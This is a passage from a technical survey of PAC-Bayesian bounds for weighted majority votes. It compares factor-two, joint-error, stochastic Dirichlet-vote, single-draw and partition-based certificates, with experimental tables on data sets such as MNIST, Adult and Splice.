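Minimising the factor-two bound increased the test error on every data set except Mushroom, where it stayed at zero. The minimisation moved nearly all of the weight to a few of the best trees, which left few errors that could cancel. Minimising the joint-error bound spread the weight over many trees. It lowered the test error slightly on five data sets and never raised it by more than 0.0044.

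A lower certificate therefore did not mean a better classifier. When Wu and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment, minimising the factor-two bound brought its certificate to 0.380, slightly below the 0.396 that Masegosa and colleagues had measured for equal weights. But the vote's test error was five times higher than with equal weights. Both certificates were valid. The bound improved because the trees' average error, which is all it measures, had fallen.

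Learning the weights helped little in these forests, because trees grown in the same way have similar error rates and equal weights are hard to beat. Wu and colleagues found that the Bennett version usually gave the most accurate vote among the pairwise bounds, but by tiny margins. On MNIST it had a test error of 0.0317, against 0.0323 for the joint-error bound and 0.0316 for equal weights. Its certificates were consistently looser than those of the joint-error bound, mainly because of the union bounds. They were 0.385 against 0.354 on MNIST, and 0.656 against 0.408 on Splice. The version without the Bennett inequality gave about the same certificates as the joint-error bound.

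The weights mattered more when the voters differed in quality. Wu and colleagues combined seven classifiers of five types, including logistic regression, a decision tree and three nearest-neighbour methods, which label an input from the most similar training examples. On the Letter dataset, equal weights gave a test error of 0.069. Minimising the factor-two bound gave 0.067, the same as the best classifier alone. Minimising the joint-error bound gave 0.054, and the Bennett version gave 0.053. The methods with lower test errors had higher certificates, at 0.159 for factor two, 0.268 for the joint error and 0.315 for the Bennett version.

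A learner can avoid that trade-off. Each theorem holds for all posteriors, so the learner can choose the weights by minimising the joint-error bound and then report a factor-two certificate for them. To report the smaller of the two bounds, the learner splits δ between them. On Letter, the average voter risk under the joint-error weights was 0.077. Twice that is 0.154, which leaves considerable room for the sampling penalty before the certificate reaches 0.268.

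These experiments show the state of the method in 2020 and 2021. Bastian and colleagues report that certificates for whole votes, which do not go through the errors of single voters or pairs, are substantially tighter. The next section covers their 2026 comparison of seven methods.

### What unlabelled data can add

Whether two voters disagree on an input does not depend on the right answer. With two labels, a learner can therefore estimate D(ρ) from inputs that nobody has labelled, which are often plentiful. Substituting J(ρ) = R(ρ) − D(ρ)/2 into the joint-error bound gives

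R(vote) ≤ 4R(ρ) − 2D(ρ).

The certificate requires an upper bound on the average voter risk, estimated from the n labelled examples, and a lower bound on the disagreement, estimated from m inputs that need not be labelled. Both bounds include the KL term, which is doubled in the disagreement bound, and each may fail with probability at most δ/2.

With 10,000 labelled examples and a million unlabelled inputs, this form gives a certificate of 0.552 in the three-voter example, which is worse than the 0.524 obtained from the labelled data alone. The disagreement is known to within 0.004 of its true value of 0.444, but the upper limit on the average voter risk is too high by about 0.025, and the bound multiplies that excess by four.

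For a good vote, the uncertainty in the joint error also shrinks faster than the uncertainty in the disagreement. The joint error is small, and the uncertainty around a very small rate shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled examples. The disagreement is large, so its uncertainty shrinks only in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of unlabelled examples. Masegosa and colleagues conclude, as a rule of thumb, that the disagreement form should give the tighter bound only when m exceeds n², which for 1,000 labelled examples means more than a million unlabelled ones.

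The C-bound gains more, because the disagreement determines its denominator and helps to bound its variance. Lacasse and colleagues' certificate estimates the joint error from labelled data and the disagreement from unlabelled data. In the three-voter example, the same million inputs reduce the C-bound certificate from 0.644 to 0.287. On Mushroom, Lacasse and colleagues simulated an unlimited supply of unlabelled data by using the disagreement on the test half, and the limit on the variance became clearly tighter. The certificate for the vote still worsened as the disagreement approached a half.

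Masegosa and colleagues tried the disagreement form, 4R(ρ) − 2D(ρ), on their largest two-label data sets. They kept between 5% and 50% of the training data as labelled examples, treated the rest as unlabelled, and repeated each split 20 times. The disagreement form had its largest advantage over the joint-error form when labels were scarcest. The gap closed as the labelled share grew, and on most data sets the joint-error form eventually gave the lower certificate.

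## Learning a distribution over whole votes, then keeping one draw

The factor-two, binomial and joint-error bounds all randomise over individual voters, and converting the result into a bound on the vote introduces a constant factor of two or four. *Learning Stochastic Majority Votes by Minimizing a PAC-Bayes Generalization Bound* (Zantedeschi, Viallard and colleagues, 2021) avoids that factor by randomising over whole votes. Its learner outputs a probability distribution over sets of weights. The resulting classifier, a stochastic vote, draws one set of weights for each prediction and takes the vote with them.

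The Seeger-Maurer theorem applies to this classifier directly, because it holds for any set of hypotheses. Here a hypothesis is a weight vector ρ, with one non-negative weight per voter and a total of one. Let Q₀ be a prior over weight vectors, chosen before seeing the data, and Q the learned posterior over them. With probability at least 1−δ, for all Q at once,

kl( E_Q[R̂(vote_ρ)] ‖ E_Q[R(vote_ρ)] ) ≤ [ KL(Q‖Q₀) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

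Both risks are now risks of votes, so inverting the binary kl gives a certificate with no further inequality. To compute this certificate, the learner needs a family of distributions over weight vectors for which it can compute the average empirical risk and the KL divergence.

### The expected error under a Dirichlet distribution

Zantedeschi and colleagues use the Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of weights that sum to one. It has a positive parameter α_j for each voter, and its density is proportional to the product of ρ_j^(α_j − 1) over all voters. The mean weight of voter j is α_j divided by the sum of all the parameters. Multiplying every parameter by ten leaves the mean weights unchanged but brings the draws much closer to those means. If every parameter is 1, all weight vectors are equally likely.

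To draw from a Dirichlet distribution, a program can draw an independent Gamma variable with shape α_j for each voter and divide each by their total. This gives a short route to the error rate. On a given example, let a be the sum of the parameters of the voters that are wrong, and b the sum for those that are right. Independent Gamma variables add up to another Gamma variable whose shape is the sum of theirs. The wrong weight W is therefore G_a/(G_a + G_b), where G_a and G_b are Gamma variables with shapes a and b, and such a ratio has a Beta distribution with parameters a and b. The probability that the drawn vote is wrong on this example is

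P(W ≥ 1/2) = I_½(b, a),

where I_x(b, a) is the regularised incomplete beta function, the probability that a Beta variable with parameters b and a is at most x. The average of this expression over the training examples is exactly E_Q[R̂(vote_ρ)]. It is differentiable in the parameters, so gradient descent can minimise the certificate itself. With more than two labels a vote can be right even though W ≥ 1/2, and the formula then gives an upper bound on the expected error.

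When a and b are whole numbers, I_½(b, a) is the probability of at least b heads in a + b − 1 fair coin flips. If one of three voters is wrong on the example, parameters (2, 2, 2) give a = 2 and b = 4, and the probability of at least four heads in five flips is 6/32, or 0.1875. Parameters (20, 20, 20) give a = 20 and b = 40, and the probability of at least 40 heads in 59 flips is 0.004. In both cases the mean weights are one third each, and a vote with those weights would be right. The errors come from draws that give the mistaken voter at least half of the weight.

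### What it costs to concentrate

A more concentrated posterior is further from the prior. For Dirichlet distributions with parameters α and β the divergence has a closed form,

KL(Q‖Q₀) = ln B(β) − ln B(α) + Σ (α_j − β_j)( ψ(α_j) − ψ(α₀) ),

where B(α) is the constant that normalises the density, α₀ is the sum of the α_j, and ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The next table applies it to the three-voter example from the previous section. Exactly one voter is wrong on every input there, so the expected error on one example is also the risk of the stochastic vote. The prior is uniform, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

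| Posterior parameters | Expected error | KL(Q‖Q₀) | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.250 | 0 | 0.268 |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0.188 | 0.24 | 0.204 |
| (20, 20, 20) | 0.004 | 2.24 | 0.008 |
| (100, 100, 100) | below 0.001 | 3.83 | 0.001 |

On this example the factor-two bound cannot go below 0.667 or the joint-error bound below 0.444, however much data there is.

The penalty becomes a problem when there are many voters. Raising every parameter from 1 to 2 adds 0.24 to the penalty with three voters and 11.5 with a hundred. In the older bounds, a posterior with equal weights incurs no penalty if the prior is uniform, however many voters there are. Zantedeschi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and add that the penalty ignores redundancy, so a hundred nearly identical voters incur the same penalty as a hundred different ones.

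The experiment on "two moons", an artificial task with two interleaved half-circles of points, shows both effects. Decision stumps are weak voters here, but a suitable combination of them separates the classes perfectly.

| Number of stumps | Factor two | Joint error | C-bound | Binomial | Stochastic vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 128 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.09 |

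The stochastic vote has by far the lowest certificate in both rows, but it is the only one whose certificate rises with the larger set of stumps. Minimising the factor-two bound, the joint-error bound or the C-bound put the weight on too few stumps to separate the classes. The binomial method fitted the task, but its certificate was loose.

Zantedeschi and colleagues also tried a sampled version of the training objective, which handles distributions without a closed form and avoids the derivatives of the incomplete beta function, which can be slow to compute. It draws several weight vectors at each step and averages their errors. Counting errors gives no useful gradient, so training replaces the jump at W = 1/2 with a steep sigmoid. On two moons with 16 stumps and more than about a hundred training points, even one draw per step matched the errors and certificates of the exact version.

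### Keeping one draw

A stochastic vote can still give different answers to the same input. Using the mean weights every time avoids this but brings back the factor of two. If the mean weights put half or more of the weight on voters that are wrong on an example, a drawn vote is wrong on that example with probability at least 1/2, so the risk of the mean vote is at most twice that of the stochastic vote. *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes* (2025) treats the step from a Dirichlet distribution to one chosen vote in more detail, and the next section covers that approach.

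In 2026 Bastian and colleagues instead drew a single weight vector from Q and used it for every prediction. This requires a single-draw bound, also called a disintegrated bound, which holds for the particular hypothesis drawn. Such bounds go back to 2007 work by Catoni and by Blanchard and Fleuret, and Bastian and colleagues apply two recent versions to weight vectors.

The first comes from Rivasplata, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2020), in *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds*. For votes it states that, with probability at least 1−δ over both the sample and the draw of ρ,

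kl( R̂(vote_ρ) ‖ R(vote_ρ) ) ≤ [ ln( Q(ρ)/Q₀(ρ) ) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n.

The log-ratio of the two densities at the drawn weights replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of that log-ratio over draws from Q.

The proof is shorter than that of the original theorem. Let φ be n times the left-hand side. When e^φ · Q₀(ρ)/Q(ρ) is averaged over draws from Q, Q(ρ) cancels and leaves the average of e^φ under the prior. Averaged over samples as well, this is at most 2√n by Maurer's moment bound. Markov's inequality then gives e^φ · Q₀(ρ)/Q(ρ) ≤ 2√n/δ with probability at least 1−δ, and taking logarithms gives the result.

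With the posterior (20, 20, 20) and a uniform prior, the pointwise penalty is 3.20 if the draw gives equal weights and 1.43 if it gives (0.45, 0.30, 0.25). Neither vote makes mistakes in the running example, and their certificates at n = 10,000 are 0.0011 and 0.0010. Both are lower than the 0.008 of the stochastic vote, whose average includes bad draws. About 1.3% of draws give one voter at least half of the weight, and the resulting vote is wrong on a third of the inputs. The certificate for such a vote would also be high, because the bound uses the empirical risk of the vote drawn.

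The guarantee is narrower than the original in that Rivasplata and colleagues prove it for a single learning rule fixed in advance, whereas the Seeger-Maurer theorem covers all posteriors at once. It therefore does not cover a user who draws twenty votes and keeps the one with the best certificate. A union bound extends it to this case by replacing δ with δ/20, which adds only ln 20, or about 3, to the numerator.

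### A penalty that does not depend on the draw

The second version comes from Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds*. It measures the distance between the whole distributions with the Rényi divergence of order λ > 1,

D_λ(Q‖Q₀) = ln( E_{Q₀}[ (Q(ρ)/Q₀(ρ))^λ ] ) / (λ − 1),

which is never smaller than the KL divergence and tends to it as λ falls to 1. For one drawn vote, the bound is

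kl( R̂(vote_ρ) ‖ R(vote_ρ) ) ≤ [ D_λ(Q‖Q₀) + ((2λ−1)/(λ−1)) · ln(2/δ) + ln(2√n) ] / n.

The proof applies Markov's inequality twice, first to the draw and then to the sample, with failure probability δ/2 each time. Each application contributes a term ln(2/δ). Between them, Hölder's inequality replaces an average under Q with one under Q₀, which multiplies the first term by λ/(λ−1). Adding the second term gives the coefficient above.

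This makes the bound more sensitive to δ. At λ = 1.5, the value Bastian and colleagues use, the coefficient is 4 and the term is 14.8 for δ = 0.05. The corresponding term in the pointwise bound, ln(1/δ), is 3.0. For the posterior (20, 20, 20), the Rényi divergence is 2.42, close to the KL divergence of 2.24, but the certificate for an error-free draw is 0.0022, about twice the pointwise one, mostly because of the larger δ term.

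In return, the penalty stays the same whichever weights the learner draws during training. Viallard and colleagues expected this to make training more stable and tested it on neural networks. They learned the prior on half of the training images, learned a Gaussian distribution over the network's weights on the other half, and drew 400 networks from that distribution. Across three image data sets, two learning rates and four noise levels, the Rényi bound gave the lowest average certificate in 20 of the 24 settings. In one setting on MNIST, its certificate was 0.011 and the pointwise one was 0.254. The pointwise penalty, which includes the random noise added to the weights at each training step, grew into the thousands in that setting.

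For votes, the ranking reversed, and the pointwise bound gave the lower average certificate on all fifteen data sets in Bastian and colleagues' experiments. A Dirichlet distribution over a hundred trees has a hundred parameters, far fewer than a neural network, so noise in the penalty probably matters less. The constant terms then determine which certificate is lower. On MNIST, they account for nearly all of the gap between the two certificates (16.04% and 16.60%).

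### Learning the voters as well

All the bounds so far require voters fixed in advance. A task with ten labels and 784 inputs would need very many fixed decision stumps, and the Dirichlet penalty grows with their number. Zantedeschi et al. and Bastian et al. therefore both split the sample in two and use each half twice.

The learner grows a random forest on the second half of the data, then uses the first half to learn a distribution over the forest's weights and to measure the error. It also does the reverse. In each direction, the voters and the prior are independent of the examples that test them. Each vote gets its own bound with failure probability δ/2, and the convexity of the binary kl combines the two. With equal halves, the pointwise version is

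kl( average of the two empirical risks ‖ average of the two true risks ) ≤ [ L₁ + L₂ + ln(8n/δ²) ] / n,

where L₁ and L₂ are the log-density ratios of the two drawn weight vectors. At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 the logarithmic term is 17.3, about twice the 8.3 of the version without a split.

This certifies the average risk of two votes, so with a certificate of 16%, one vote could have a risk of 20% and the other 12%. The proof also gives a separate bound for each vote, based on half of the examples. Averaging the two sets of weights merges the forests into a single vote but doubles the bound. The merged vote can have half of its weight wrong only if at least one of the original votes does, so its risk is at most the sum of their two bounds.

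### Seven methods on fifteen data sets

Bastian and colleagues compared their two single-draw methods with the exact and sampled stochastic votes and with three older methods, which minimise the factor-two, joint-error and binomial bounds. They left out the C-bound, which existing methods cannot easily minimise on large data sets. The results are averages over ten runs, each using 80% of the data for training and 20% for testing, with δ = 0.05.

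The voters were decision stumps with ten thresholds per feature on the nine two-label data sets, and two forests of 100 trees, one grown on each half of the training data, on the six data sets with more labels. All parameters of the Dirichlet priors were 0.5, and the binomial method drew 100 voters. To train a single-draw method, the program draws one weight vector for each small batch of examples, computes the bound for that vote with the sigmoid in place of the error count, and adjusts the Dirichlet parameters by gradient descent. After training, it draws the final weights and computes the certificate on the full training set with the true error count.

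The certificates, in per cent, were as follows. The first nine data sets have two labels.

| Data set | Factor two | Joint error | Binomial | Stochastic, exact | Stochastic, sampled | Single draw, Rényi | Single draw, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 12.30 | 21.02 | 11.44 | 4.68 | 5.34 | 6.60 | 5.95 |
| TicTacToe | 76.47 | 100.20 | 79.50 | 42.74 | 43.36 | 48.69 | 45.58 |
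| Svmguide | 17.81 | 28.56 | 22.30 | 9.26 | 9.44 | 12.40 | 9.80 |
| Haberman | 75.73 | 110.58 | 80.36 | 42.17 | 44.26 | 54.77 | 51.45 |
| Phishing | 25.73 | 35.64 | 24.63 | 13.56 | 15.25 | 16.47 | 15.26 |
| Cod-RNA | 49.45 | 60.55 | 36.20 | 15.90 | 17.15 | 20.18 | 18.16 |
| Adult | 46.93 | 53.27 | 41.04 | 24.82 | 26.74 | 27.32 | 26.79 |
| Splice | 54.67 | 63.65 | 46.40 | 32.07 | 35.82 | 31.72 | 29.25 |
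| Australian | 43.32 | 69.46 | 54.45 | 28.57 | 29.47 | 35.91 | 33.00 |
| Pendigits | 21.69 | 17.41 | 9.01 | 4.80 | 4.86 | 5.97 | 5.10 |
| Shuttle | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Sensorless | 2.19 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Protein | 112.64 | 138.57 | 127.29 | 59.00 | 58.77 | 60.27 | 59.17 |
| MNIST | 47.16 | 44.81 | 30.78 | 15.94 | 15.98 | 16.60 | 16.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.20 | 58.69 | 44.25 | 22.56 | 22.56 | 23.26 | 22.61 |

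The four methods that bound votes directly have lower certificates than the three older ones on every data set, often by half. On Protein, the older certificates are all vacuous and the new ones are about 59%, which is only a modest guarantee because guessing uniformly among the three labels is wrong 67% of the time.

Fixing one draw raises the certificate only slightly on the large data sets. On MNIST, the pointwise certificate is 0.10 percentage points above that of the exact stochastic vote. The increase is larger on small data sets. On Haberman, which has 306 patients, the pointwise certificate is 51.45% and the exact one is 42.17%. Splice is the only data set where the single-draw methods have lower average certificates than the exact method. The exact method's certificates there have a standard deviation of 22.65 points over the ten runs, so a few failed runs probably explain their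 high average.

Single-draw training also saves time, because each step computes the error of only one vote. On MNIST, the Rényi version took about 2,160 seconds and the exact stochastic vote took 5,043. The pointwise version's training time was less predictable, and on Mushrooms it took 455 seconds, compared with 129 for the Rényi version and 335 for the exact stochastic vote.

### Lower certificates without lower errors

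The test errors tell a different story. The table gives them in per cent for seven of the data sets.

| Data set | Factor two | Joint error | Binomial | Stochastic, exact | Stochastic, sampled | Single draw, Rényi | Single draw, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 4.60 | 4.60 | 1.08 | 1.34 | 1.27 | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Phishing | 11.26 | 10.14 | 6.82 | 8.17 | 7.98 | 8.22 | 7.93 |
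| Cod-RNA | 23.52 | 22.93 | 12.38 | 12.83 | 13.39 | 16.87 | 14.67 |
| Adult | 22.14 | 16.96 | 16.21 | 22.25 | 24.07 | 24.07 | 24.07 |
| Splice | 22.28 | 12.79 | 7.10 | 14.39 | 14.46 | 10.61 | 10.09 |
| Protein | 54.37 | 63.47 | 59.33 | 54.79 | 54.91 | 55.00 | 55.43 |
| MNIST | 22.41 | 14.34 | 14.48 | 14.87 | 14.87 | 14.81 | 14.80 |

One of the three older methods has the lowest average test error on every data set except Svmguide, one of the fifteen, where the exact stochastic vote has a slightly lower error. The margins are often small, and Bastian and colleagues describe the test errors as comparable overall. But the binomial method has the lowest error on seven of the nine two-label tasks, sometimes by a clear margin. Its certificates on these tasks are up to about twice as high as those of the new methods.

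Zantedeschi and colleagues noticed in 2021 that their method's accuracy advantage on the two moons dataset did not carry over to real data. They suspected that noise in the inputs and labels was the cause. Their objective counts a vote as right or wrong and ignores how close W is to 1/2, so a narrowly correct vote on a training example counts as much as one with a wide margin.

On MNIST, the certificate of 16.04% looks unusually close to the test error of 14.80%, but that test error may include digits that the vote gets right. Masegosa and colleagues measured a test error of only 3.1% on MNIST with 100 equally weighted trees, and growing the trees on half of the data is unlikely to explain such a large difference. It is more likely that the errors are counted differently. Zantedeschi and colleagues count an example as wrong whenever W ≥ 1/2, and Bastian and colleagues follow their protocol.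 With ten labels, this count can include many digits that the vote gets right. If the test errors in the table use the same count, which is an inference from these figures, the certificate is close to the quantity it bounds but several times the vote's actual error rate.

### The Adult result

That explanation does not apply to Adult, which has only two labels. About 24% of the people in the data earn more than $50,000 a year, the threshold for high income. The pointwise single-draw method has a certificate of 26.79% and a test error of 24.07%, with a standard deviation of 0.00 over the ten runs. The Rényi version and the sampled stochastic vote have the same test error and standard deviation.

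A classifier that predicts "no more than $50,000" for everyone would have this error rate. Three methods with ten random starts each would be unlikely to reach the same figure otherwise, so training probably ended each time with a vote that ignores its input, although Bastian and colleagues report only the error rates and not the predictions. If so, the certificate is valid and within three percentage points of the measured error, but the classifier has no practical use. The binomial method's certificate is much looser, at 41.04%, but its vote is wrong on only 16.21% of the test examples.

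The penalty may have contributed. Ten thresholds on each of 123 features give at least 1,230 stumps, and moving that many Dirichlet parameters away from the prior adds a lot to the penalty. But better solutions could be found. The exact stochastic vote has an average certificate of 24.82%, while a classifier with a training error of 24.1% could not have a certificate below about 25.2% on a sample of this size, even with no penalty, so some of the exact method's runs must have found votes with both a lower error and a lower certificate. The other three methods minimise a smoothed objective from random draws, and they appear to have become stuck at the constant answer.

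A possible remedy is to centre a Dirichlet distribution on the binomial method's weights and compute the certificate of the resulting stochastic vote, since the theorem holds for any posterior. If that vote had a training error of 16.2% and a KL divergence below about 800, its certificate would be below 26.79%.

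## Certifying one chosen vote by splitting its risk

A single-draw bound certifies a vote drawn at random. Users often want a certificate for a particular set of weights, such as the mean of the learned distribution, which this bound does not provide. Benjamin Leblanc and Pascal Germain address this problem in *A Framework for Bounding Deterministic Risk with PAC-Bayes*, posted in October 2025 and revised in November 2026. They start from an equation that links the risk of any chosen classifier to the risk of the randomised one.

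### An exact relation between two risks

Let h be the chosen classifier and let G be the risk of the randomised classifier. Let i be the randomised classifier's risk on the examples that h gets wrong, and o its risk on the examples that h gets right. A new example is of the first kind with probability R(h), so

G = R(h)·i + (1 − R(h))·o.

Solving for R(h) gives, whenever i and o differ,

R(h) = (G − o) / (i − o).

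This equality holds for every classifier and every posterior. In the earlier example, two of three equally weighted voters are wrong together on 15% of the inputs and no voter is wrong elsewhere, so the average voter risk G is 0.10. Two thirds of the weight is wrong where the vote is wrong, so i = 2/3, and none is wrong where the vote is right, so o = 0. The formula gives 0.10/(2/3) = 0.15, which is the vote's true risk. In the other example, each voter is wrong on a different tenth of the inputs and the vote is always right, so o equals G and the formula gives 0.

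A certificate needs an upper limit on G and lower limits on i and o. Putting these into the formula gives an upper limit on R(h), as long as the limit on i is larger than the limit on o. The Seeger-Maurer theorem gives the limit on G. When a weighted vote is wrong, at least half of the weight is on wrong voters, so i ≥ 1/2. With the trivial limit o ≥ 0, the formula becomes R(h) ≤ 2G, the factor-two bound, which can be improved only with better limits on i and o.

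Bastian and colleagues use the same identity for fairness between groups. This also requires bounds in the opposite directions, and a later section covers it.

### Why the sample cannot supply o and i

The obvious approach is to measure o and i on the training sample. For a classifier h that somebody fixed before seeing the sample, this works. Leblanc and Germain prove a version of the Seeger-Maurer theorem for each of the two quantities. It bounds the binary kl between the measured and the true value of i by

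[ KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / (number of training examples that h gets wrong),

and the bound for o has the number of examples that h gets right in the denominator.

The theorem does not cover a vote whose weights were learned from the same sample. Its training errors are not a random selection of the errors it will make later. Training shifts weight so that less than half of it is wrong on as many examples as possible, so the remaining errors may be ones where, say, 80% of the weight is wrong. On new examples the vote may also make many narrow errors, with 51% of the weight wrong. The measured i would then be too high and the certificate too low.

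Even for a fixed classifier, the estimate of i is often useless, because it is measured only on the classifier's errors, and a good classifier makes few. With n = 10,000 and an error rate of 1%, there are only 100 errors. If KL(ρ‖π) = 5 and δ = 0.05, the bound on the kl is 13.29/100, or 0.133. If the randomised classifier is wrong on 60% of its predictions for those 100 examples, the lower limit on i is about 0.35, which is weaker than the 0.5 that holds for every weighted vote without any data.

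### Worst-case values from the weights

Leblanc and Germain therefore look for limits on i that follow from the weights alone. These limits hold with certainty for every set of weights, so they use none of δ and apply however the learner chose the vote.

The simplest case is a categorical posterior, which draws one voter with probability equal to its weight. On a given example the drawn voter is wrong with probability W, the total weight of the wrong voters. So i is the average of W over the examples where W ≥ 1/2. W is always the sum of some subset of the weights, so the smallest value it can take on these examples is the smallest subset sum that is at least 1/2.

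Finding this sum is the partition problem: split a list of numbers into two groups whose totals are as equal as possible. If s is the larger of the two totals, then i ≥ s and

R(vote) ≤ G/s.

The multiplier on G is 1/s, which lies between 1 and 2.

| Weights | Larger half-sum s | Multiplier 1/s |
|---|---|---|
| One voter with all the weight | 1 | 1 |
| Three equal weights | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
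| 101 equal weights | 0.505 | 1.98 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 |

For three equally weighted voters with an average error of 0.10 and an upper limit of 0.116 on G, the certificate falls from 0.232 to 0.174. With the true G in place of its upper limit, the bound is 0.15, which is the true risk of the worse of the two votes described above. The other vote never errs but gets the same certificate, because this bound uses nothing about the data except G. The joint-error bound can differ between the two votes.

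The bound also doesn't depend on which voters can be wrong together. Ten stumps that split one feature at ten thresholds can produce only 11 combinations of answers, but the partition problem ranges over all 1,024 subsets. With many voters, unless a few dominate, some subset will nearly always have a total weight extremely close to one half, whether or not its voters can all be wrong together, and the multiplier will be back at 2. For example, sixty voters have about 10¹⁸ subsets, but sixty weights stored in 32 bits each have at most a few hundred billion different totals.

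### What concentrated weights gain

With a categorical posterior, G is an average of the voters' risks, so it cannot be lower than the best voter's risk. Leblanc and Germain note this limitation in an appendix to the revised version. The multiplier is at least 1 and is smallest when one voter has all the weight. If the formula uses true risks, the bound G/s is therefore lowest when the best voter decides alone, where it equals that voter's risk, so minimising the bound gives no reason to combine voters.

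Only the KL penalty favours spreading the weight over many voters, and its effect is usually too small. In the earlier example with 1,000 stumps, spreading the weight over a hundred good stumps gave the randomised classifier a slightly lower certificate than using the single best one, 0.114 against 0.116. For the vote, the multiplier is 2 for the hundred stumps and 1 for the single stump, so the certificates are 0.228 and 0.116. They would be the same even if the hundred stumps made independent errors and their vote was almost perfect.

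The categorical partition bound is most useful for a few voters with uneven weights, since the ordinary union bound is slightly tighter for a single voter. When a vote benefits from its voters' errors cancelling, certifying it requires a randomised classifier that also benefits from the cancellation, so the classifier must draw whole votes.

### Dirichlet and Gaussian posteriors

With a Dirichlet posterior, the randomised classifier is the stochastic vote of the previous section, and h is the vote that uses the mean weights. If the wrong voters' parameters add up to a and those of the right voters to b, a drawn vote is wrong with probability I_½(b, a). This probability rises with a, so its smallest value on an example that h gets wrong again comes from the most even split. Let s now be the larger half-sum of the parameters and α₀ their total. Then

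i ≥ I_½(α₀ − s, s), and o ≥ 0.

For three voters with parameters (2, 2, 2), the half-sums are 4 and 2. The limit on i is the probability of at least two heads in five coin flips, which is 26/32, or 0.8125, so the multiplier is 1.23. With parameters (20, 20, 20), the multiplier is only 1.004, because the draws are so similar to the mean vote that they nearly always err when it does.

A Gaussian posterior draws each voter's weight from a normal distribution with a learned mean and a variance of 1. The weights may be negative and need not add up to one. With two labels and N voters answering −1 or +1, the weighted sum of the answers has a standard deviation of √N. Let d be the difference between the half-sums in the most even split of the absolute means, and let T be the sum of all the absolute means. If Φ is the standard normal distribution function, the limits are

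i ≥ Φ(d/√N), and o ≥ 1 − Φ(T/√N).

Here the limit on o is better than zero, because a random draw of weights can produce a wrong vote even when all the voters are right. This unavoidable noise can be subtracted from G.

The next table shows the bounds for a set of just three voters, equally weighted and each wrong on a different third of the inputs, so the true risk of the vote is 0. Here n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. The categorical prior gives the voters equal weights, the Dirichlet prior is uniform, and the Gaussian prior is centred on zero.

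| Posterior | G | Limit on i | Limit on o | Bound with true G | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical, equal weights | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.529 |
| Dirichlet (2, 2, 2) | 0.188 | 0.813 | 0 | 0.231 | 0.251 |
| Dirichlet (20, 20, 20) | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Gaussian, means (1, 1, 1) | 0.282 | 0.718 | 0.042 | 0.355 | 0.385 |
| Gaussian, means (5, 5, 5) | 0.002 | 0.998 | below 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

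All five rows give certificates for the same deterministic vote. Scaling up either the Gaussian means or the Dirichlet parameters moves the draws closer to that vote and increases the KL term.

This works so well because three equal weights cannot split evenly. With 100 equal voters, the weights can split 50 to 50, so the multiplier is 2 for all three posteriors, however concentrated the distribution. With 101 equal voters, the most even split is 51 to 50. For that split, the categorical multiplier is 1.98, and a Dirichlet distribution with every parameter at 20 gives about 1.5. The Dirichlet distribution's KL divergence from the uniform prior is about 110.

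The categorical and Dirichlet bounds extend to more than two labels if the risk counts every example with W ≥ 1/2 as an error. For Gaussian weights and k labels, Leblanc and Germain derive an exact expression for the risk of the randomised classifier, based on the probability that k − 1 correlated normal variables are all negative. They find no matching limits on i and o, so with more than two labels they use Gaussian weights only in the older bounds.

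### Solving the partition problem

The partition problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Most practical cases are easy, though, especially when there are more numbers to split than bits in each number. There are then many near-perfect splits, and a search soon finds one.

In the experiments below, Leblanc and Germain report average solving times between 10 and 124 milliseconds, the longest being for Adult, which has up to 1,250 stumps. They set a five-second limit, which the solver never reached. If it does reach the limit, a user can fall back on i ≥ 1/2. This keeps the certificate valid, whereas using a split less even than the best one would overstate s and make the certificate too low. On a laptop processor, the solving time was negligible up to about 10,000 voters and reached about 50 seconds at 100,000.

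The solution also jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent cannot minimise the partition bound directly. The learner first minimises the ordinary PAC-Bayesian bound on G. It then adjusts the result as long as the partition bound keeps falling:

- It sets the smallest weights to zero, since small weights are what make an even split possible.
- It changes the weights one at a time, raising those in the heavier group and lowering those in the lighter one.
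- It rescales all the parameters together, where the posterior allows this.

The bound on G holds for all posteriors at once, so it needs no correction for these changes. They take longer than the partition problem because each one calls the solver many times. Changing the weights one at a time took 67 seconds on Adult and less than eight on every other data set. In the revised version's test of each step, the gains were small or absent on many data sets and useful on some, and the test error hardly changed.

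### Twelve data sets

Leblanc and Germain tested the method on twelve of the fifteen data sets in the previous section, using the same kinds of voters. They used decision stumps for the seven data sets with two labels and 200 trees for the other five, with 100 grown on each half of the training data.

They compared the partition bound with the factor-two, joint-error and binomial bounds, with the C-bound on two-label tasks, and with a bound based on the VC dimension. For a weighted vote, the VC dimension equals the number of voters, so that bound loosens with each added voter, even one with hardly any weight. For each method, they tried every posterior it could handle and kept the one with the lowest certificate. The table gives the 2025 results in per cent, averaged over five runs. Among the older methods, the one with the lowest certificate is often not the one with the lowest test error.

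| Data set | Lowest older certificate | Partition certificate | Test error with the partition bound | Lowest test error of an older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 46.9 | 23.2 | 21.7 | 15.8 |
| Cod-RNA | 38.8 | 24.7 | 23.6 | 11.7 |
| Haberman | 75.2 | 37.8 | 26.5 | 26.1 |
| Mushrooms | 12.2 | 7.9 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| Phishing | 25.8 | 25.8 | 11.1 | 6.4 |
| Svmguide | 17.4 | 8.7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
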